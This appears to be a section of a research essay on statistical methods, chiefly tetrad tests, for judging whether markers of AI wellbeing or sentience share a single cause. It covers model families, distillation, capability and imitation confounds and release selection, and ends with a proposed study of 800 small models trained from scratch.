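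Internal markers can be just as uniform. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pattern of activations that distinguishes sentences about pain from sentences about fear, other negative emotions and harmless bodily sensations. They found one in each of the 25 models they tested. In the main version of the test, the pattern separated pain sentences from the others with a score of at least 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small models did about as well as large ones.

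One recent marker does vary across models. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), a model writes short passages about two zones with meaningless names. The researchers then feed the same text back to it, adding a positive or negative pattern to its activations only during the passages about one zone. They switch the pattern off and ask the model to choose a zone. The visible text is the same in every condition, so only the model's stored internal state can change the choice. The pattern had a robust effect in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The size of the effect gives each model a graded score, which suits a tetrad test better than a yes/no result, but seven models are far too few to run one.

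The largest sample, 56 models according to the Center for AI Safety's *Empirical research sheds light on AI wellbeing*, comes from the Center's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). *AI Wellbeing* measures "functional wellbeing" in several ways, including choices and self-reports, and finds that the measures agree more closely in larger models. To make that comparison, researchers must calculate agreement within each model, across experiences such as being thanked or insulted. The result therefore does not show that models with one marker tend to have the others.

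*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a factor analysis with the same structure, run separately for each model on its ratings of the tasks it performed. In most models, ratings of ability, confidence, effort and understanding formed one factor, and ratings of pleasantness, goal and esteem formed another. In some smaller models, all the ratings formed a single factor.

Data of this kind could support a tetrad test now, with one row per experience instead of one per model. The test would be about the model's changing states, not its capacity for sentience. Interventions could strengthen the test. The Center for AI Safety optimised texts and images using only models' choices, and found that these inputs also shifted self-reports and the tone of responses. If a single latent variable caused these shifts, their sizes would also be proportional to the measures' loadings on it.

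### Whether a marker means the same in every model

A tetrad test on pooled data assumes that each marker measures the same thing in every model. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested this assumption for preferences. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five question formats. Hung excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. Among the remaining five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, and 12.4% held across formats. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 formats to measure a model's ranking of the outcomes with a reliability of 0.80.

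Prompt format can have a large effect, even within a single model. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), gemma-2-9b-it could choose the option worth the most points or one worth fewer points that the prompt described as pleasurable. It chose the pleasurable option 98% of the time when the prompt gave the pleasure's intensity as a number, and 0.25% of the time when it used words such as "mild" and "intense". A marker based on only one format would classify the model as either strongly attracted to pleasure or indifferent to it, depending on the format.

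Comparisons between self-reports and behaviour raise the same difficulty. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that stated preferences generally correlated with behaviour, but only some models showed this consistently.

The precision of a measurement can also depend on the model. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses probes to measure wellbeing from a model's activations by comparing sad and happy text. The gap between the two was 3.3 standard deviations in the smallest Gemma model and 6.3 in the largest. If other markers are also easier to detect in larger models, their scores could all rise with model size because of how researchers measure them.

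Researchers can check for these problems by estimating the loadings separately in each family of models. If a marker has a loading of 0.7 in one family and −0.3 in another, pooling the two families will distort the covariances. A drawback is that the check requires many models in each family.

### Shared ancestry and the effective sample size

Models made from the same base model resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information. Suppose a sample contains n models in families of m, and that two models of the same family correlate at ρ on a marker. For estimating an average, the sample is worth

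n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. This is the effective sample size. With 300 models in 20 families of 15 and a within-family correlation of 0.8, it is

300 / (1 + 14 × 0.8) = 300 / 12.2 = 24.6

Adding more models to the same families barely helps. Even with unlimited models in each, 20 families would count as only 20/0.8 = 25 independent models.

The formula is exact for averages. For the covariance of two normally distributed markers, ρ² replaces ρ if the family resemblance is equally strong throughout. This raises the effective sample size from 25 to about 30, which makes little difference here.

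The table applies Wishart's standard error to the earlier example, which has two markers on each of two factors and one tetrad difference of 0.126. The distillation row is explained below.

| Sample | Effective sample size | Expected result, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent models | 300 | 3.7 |
| 300 models in 20 families | 25 | 1.0 |
| One model from each of the 20 families | 20 | 0.8 |
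| 300 models in 20 families, with distillation between families | 10 | 0.5 |

A test at the 5% level would detect the second factor about 95% of the time with 300 independent models, but about one time in six with 25.

Ignoring the families creates the opposite error. Researchers who treated the 300 models as independent would calculate a standard error less than a third of its true size, so they would reject the single-cause hypothesis more than half the time even if it were true.

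If every developer used the same training text to the same extent, it would shift all the models equally. A uniform shift doesn't change covariances, so the effective sample size would not fall, though the results would apply only to models trained on that text. The effective sample size does fall when some developers share more text with one another than with the rest.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, links families that have no base model in common. Suppose the 20 families fall into five groups of four, with each group distilled from a different model, and that models from different families in the same group correlate at 0.4. Each model then correlates at 0.8 with 14 others and at 0.4 with another 45. The divisor rises from 12.2 to 30.2, and the 300 models count as about 10 independent ones. Developers do not always disclose distillation, so researchers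 might not know which families to group together.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could pass on the original model's self-reports and choices but not its internal organisation. Behavioural and internal markers would then form separate clusters, even if a single cause connected them in the original models.

Researchers would have to estimate the within-family correlation for each marker. It is probably very high for the pain direction, since Tagliabue and colleagues found similar results in base models and in versions of them trained to follow instructions. It may be lower for Berg and Kaiser's marker. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before further training and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some answers over others. Qwen3-14B showed the effect clearly, but the larger Qwen3-32B did not.

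### Obtaining more independent evidence

The simplest remedy is to use one model per family. In the example, this makes the ordinary formulas valid again and reduces the effective sample size only from 25 to 20. But 20 models are still too few, because the study would need about 200 independent families for the expected result to be three standard errors from zero.

Biologists have the same problem with species, which resemble one another because they share ancestors. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed analyzing the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species inherited the same traits from their common ancestor, so any difference between them arose after they separated. Each split in the family tree yields one difference, and under a simple model of evolution these differences are independent.

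The method may be easier to apply to AI models, because researchers can often download the ancestral base model. They can subtract its scores from those of its descendants, which leaves the changes that each descendant's own training produced. In the example, comparisons within families would provide 280 independent differences, provided developers fine-tuned the models on different data.

This method has two drawbacks. Features that are the same throughout a family, such as its architecture, disappear from the analysis. The remaining differences are also small, so measurement error makes up a larger share of them. If error accounts for half their variance, every correlation is halved and the tetrad difference falls from 0.126 to about 0.03. Even with 280 independent differences, that is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Researchers would therefore need to repeat each measurement many times.

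A family tree is also too simple for models that developers made by merging or distilling several others. More general methods can handle such links by assigning an expected correlation to each pair of models, but researchers then need to know or estimate those correlations.

The most reliable solution is to train many models from scratch, as Phua did with small agents. Researchers would know each model's full history and could randomly vary its design and training data. Varying only the random starting values would not be enough, because the models could be near-copies of one another. The models would have to be small to keep the cost down, so they might lack some markers. Tagliabue and colleagues' smallest models had 2 billion parameters, and nobody knows how many markers appear in much smaller models.

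### General capability

Even with more independent models, a single factor behind the markers could be something other than sentience. Larger and better-trained models may remember more, judge their own answers better and learn new rules faster, just as they score higher on most benchmarks. If this general capability were all that connected the markers, they would pass every tetrad test.

The obvious response is to measure capability with benchmarks and adjust for it, using the partial correlation of each pair of markers given the benchmark score. For markers 1 and 2 this is

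(r₁₂ − r₁c r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

where r₁c and r₂c are the markers' correlations with the benchmark score. If capability were the only connection and the score measured it perfectly, the result would be zero.

Real benchmark scores are imperfect. Suppose that capability influences each marker with a loading of 0.7, and that the score correlates with true capability at 0.9. The markers correlate with one another at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and with the score at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. After adjustment, a correlation of

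(0.49 − 0.63²) / (1 − 0.63²) = 0.15

remains. Researchers might mistake it for the effect of a separate cause such as sentience.

Suppose instead that sentience is the only cause of the markers, with the same loadings. The score measures capability perfectly, and sentience and capability correlate at 0.9. Adjusting for the score still cuts the correlation between markers from 0.49 to 0.15, but now it removes most of the effect of a real common cause. With 25 independent models, the standard error of the adjusted correlation is about 0.2, so researchers would probably conclude that capability explained all of the correlation between the markers.

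The adjustment cannot distinguish these two cases. It is also unclear whether to adjust for capability at all if it helps produce sentience, or if sentience improves performance. Chandaria and colleagues find that markers of consciousness overlap with features of intelligence, so a correlation as high as 0.9 is plausible.

It is better to keep the benchmarks as extra variables and test whether they belong to the same cluster as the markers. If capability causes both, two markers and two benchmarks will pass all three tetrad tests. If the markers have a separate cause, two of the tests should fail. With loadings of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.9 between the causes, the expected tetrad difference is only 0.046, so researchers would need about 1,200 independent models to place it three standard errors from zero.

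### Training on human descriptions of experience

Human writing could also produce a single factor. People describe pain together with distress, avoidance and the wish for relief, so a model that learns this pattern well may reproduce all of them. The latent variable would then be how well a model has learned to imitate beings that have experiences. Chandaria and colleagues point out that this explanation does not apply to animals, which do not acquire their pain behaviour by imitating other creatures in pain.

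Internal markers have the same problem. Chandaria and colleagues describe research that found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations influence the model's behaviour and are arranged by pleasantness and arousal, dimensions that psychologists also find in human emotions. The model could have learned this arrangement from patterns in human text, whether or not it feels anything.

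The hidden-valence experiment is less open to this objection because the zone names mean nothing and no visible word reveals which zone the researchers altered. The effect was also nearly absent in the OLMo base model, which suggests that learning to predict human text is not enough to produce it. But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zones. Berg and Kaiser infer that the models treated the hidden state as a property of the zone rather than a record of how they had felt there.

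Later training could link markers too. If a developer trains a model to deny having feelings, several kinds of self-report may become less frequent together. Differences in this training between developers would then create a factor among the self-reports that was unrelated to the models' other properties.

Researchers could measure imitation by testing how well a model predicts what fictional characters feel and do, then adjust for this score. That would have the same drawbacks as adjusting for capability. Training some models with human descriptions of experience and others without them would be more informative, because researchers would control the supposed cause directly.

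### Which models researchers get to study

The way developers choose models for release can create correlations. Suppose that capability and expressions of distress are unrelated among all the models a developer trains, but that the developer prefers capable models that express little distress. If it gives the two traits equal weight and releases the top 20%, they correlate at 0.64 among the released models, because a model that expresses a lot of distress is released only if it is unusually capable.

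Selection can also produce vanishing tetrad differences, as it did with Dai and colleagues' four unrelated variables. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying model versions saved during training, which some developers publish. Berg and Kaiser used four stages of OLMo-2-32B this way, though these stages still belong to a model that its developer chose to release.

Missing answers are another form of selection. Hung had to exclude three models, including Claude, whose developer publishes assessments of its models' welfare. If models that refuse to answer also differ on other markers, dropping them will bias the covariances.

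### A proposed study

Nobody has carried out the following proposed design. Researchers would train 800 small language models from scratch. They would randomly vary each model's size, architecture and amount of training, and would train some models to judge their own confidence. They would also randomly assign each model to train on ordinary text, text with half of the descriptions of experience removed, or text with as many of them removed as possible.

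The researchers would then measure 12 markers in every model, using several question formats for each:

- **Valence:** choosing between zones after hidden steering, giving up points to avoid an outcome that previously produced a negative state, switching off an imposed negative state, and responding internally to harm directed at the model.
- **Self-monitoring:** knowing whether it remembers something, being more confident in correct answers, noticing a concept that researchers have inserted into its activations, and predicting its own choices.
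- **Flexible learning:** adapting when a rule reverses, linking events separated by a delay, learning combinations of cues, and using one piece of information in several tasks.

The tests should avoid words such as "pain", because models trained without descriptions of experience might not understand them. Automated scoring would use a separate evaluator for each marker. The researchers would also give every model six benchmarks of general capability. A pilot study would identify markers that hardly vary or that give different results in different formats. The researchers would not remove a marker merely because it failed to fit a single factor.

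The researchers would use 400 models to find clusters and the other 400 to test them. With 400 independent models and loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a tetrad difference reaches three standard errors if the two causes correlate at about 0.7. Distinguishing causes that correlate more strongly would require a larger study. If the markers had curved relations to the latent variable, the researchers would use the generalized tetrad test.

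FCI would use the randomised training features as outside variables, with the rule that no marker can cause them. The researchers would run a stable version of FCI, so that the order of the variables doesn't affect which edges it removes. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes this version as more reproducible in small samples. Finally, the researchers would alter activations in some of the models and check whether the markers shifted in proportion to their loadings.

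The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Markers and benchmarks | Effect of removing descriptions of experience | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause distinct from capability and imitation | The markers form one cluster and the benchmarks another | The cluster remains | All markers shift in proportion to their loadings |
| Several correlated causes | The markers form two or more clusters | The clusters remain | The ratio of the shifts depends on which cause researchers alter |
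| General capability | Markers and benchmarks form one cluster | The cluster remains | Markers and benchmarks shift together |
| Imitation of human text | The markers form one cluster in models trained on ordinary text | The correlations weaken or disappear | Scores for imitating fictional characters shift with the markers |
| Markers that reinforce one another | The markers may form one cluster | The cluster remains | Training one marker raises it more than its loading predicts |
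| Selection for release | Released models show a cluster but the 800 new models do not | No cluster to remove | Changing one marker leaves the others unchanged |

To test the selection hypothesis, the researchers would give the same battery to one model from each released family. With about 20 families, they could detect only a large difference between the released models and the new ones. A correlation of 0.64 among the released models would be high enough for them to detect the difference, but 0.3 would not.

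If the markers stopped correlating in models trained without descriptions of experience, the simplest explanation would be that imitation had produced the correlations in other models. But the filtering might also have weakened the correlations by making the models less capable. To check, the researchers should train another group of models on text with the same amount of unrelated material removed, such as descriptions of sport. If the correlations weakened equally in both groups, the missing descriptions of experience would not be the reason.
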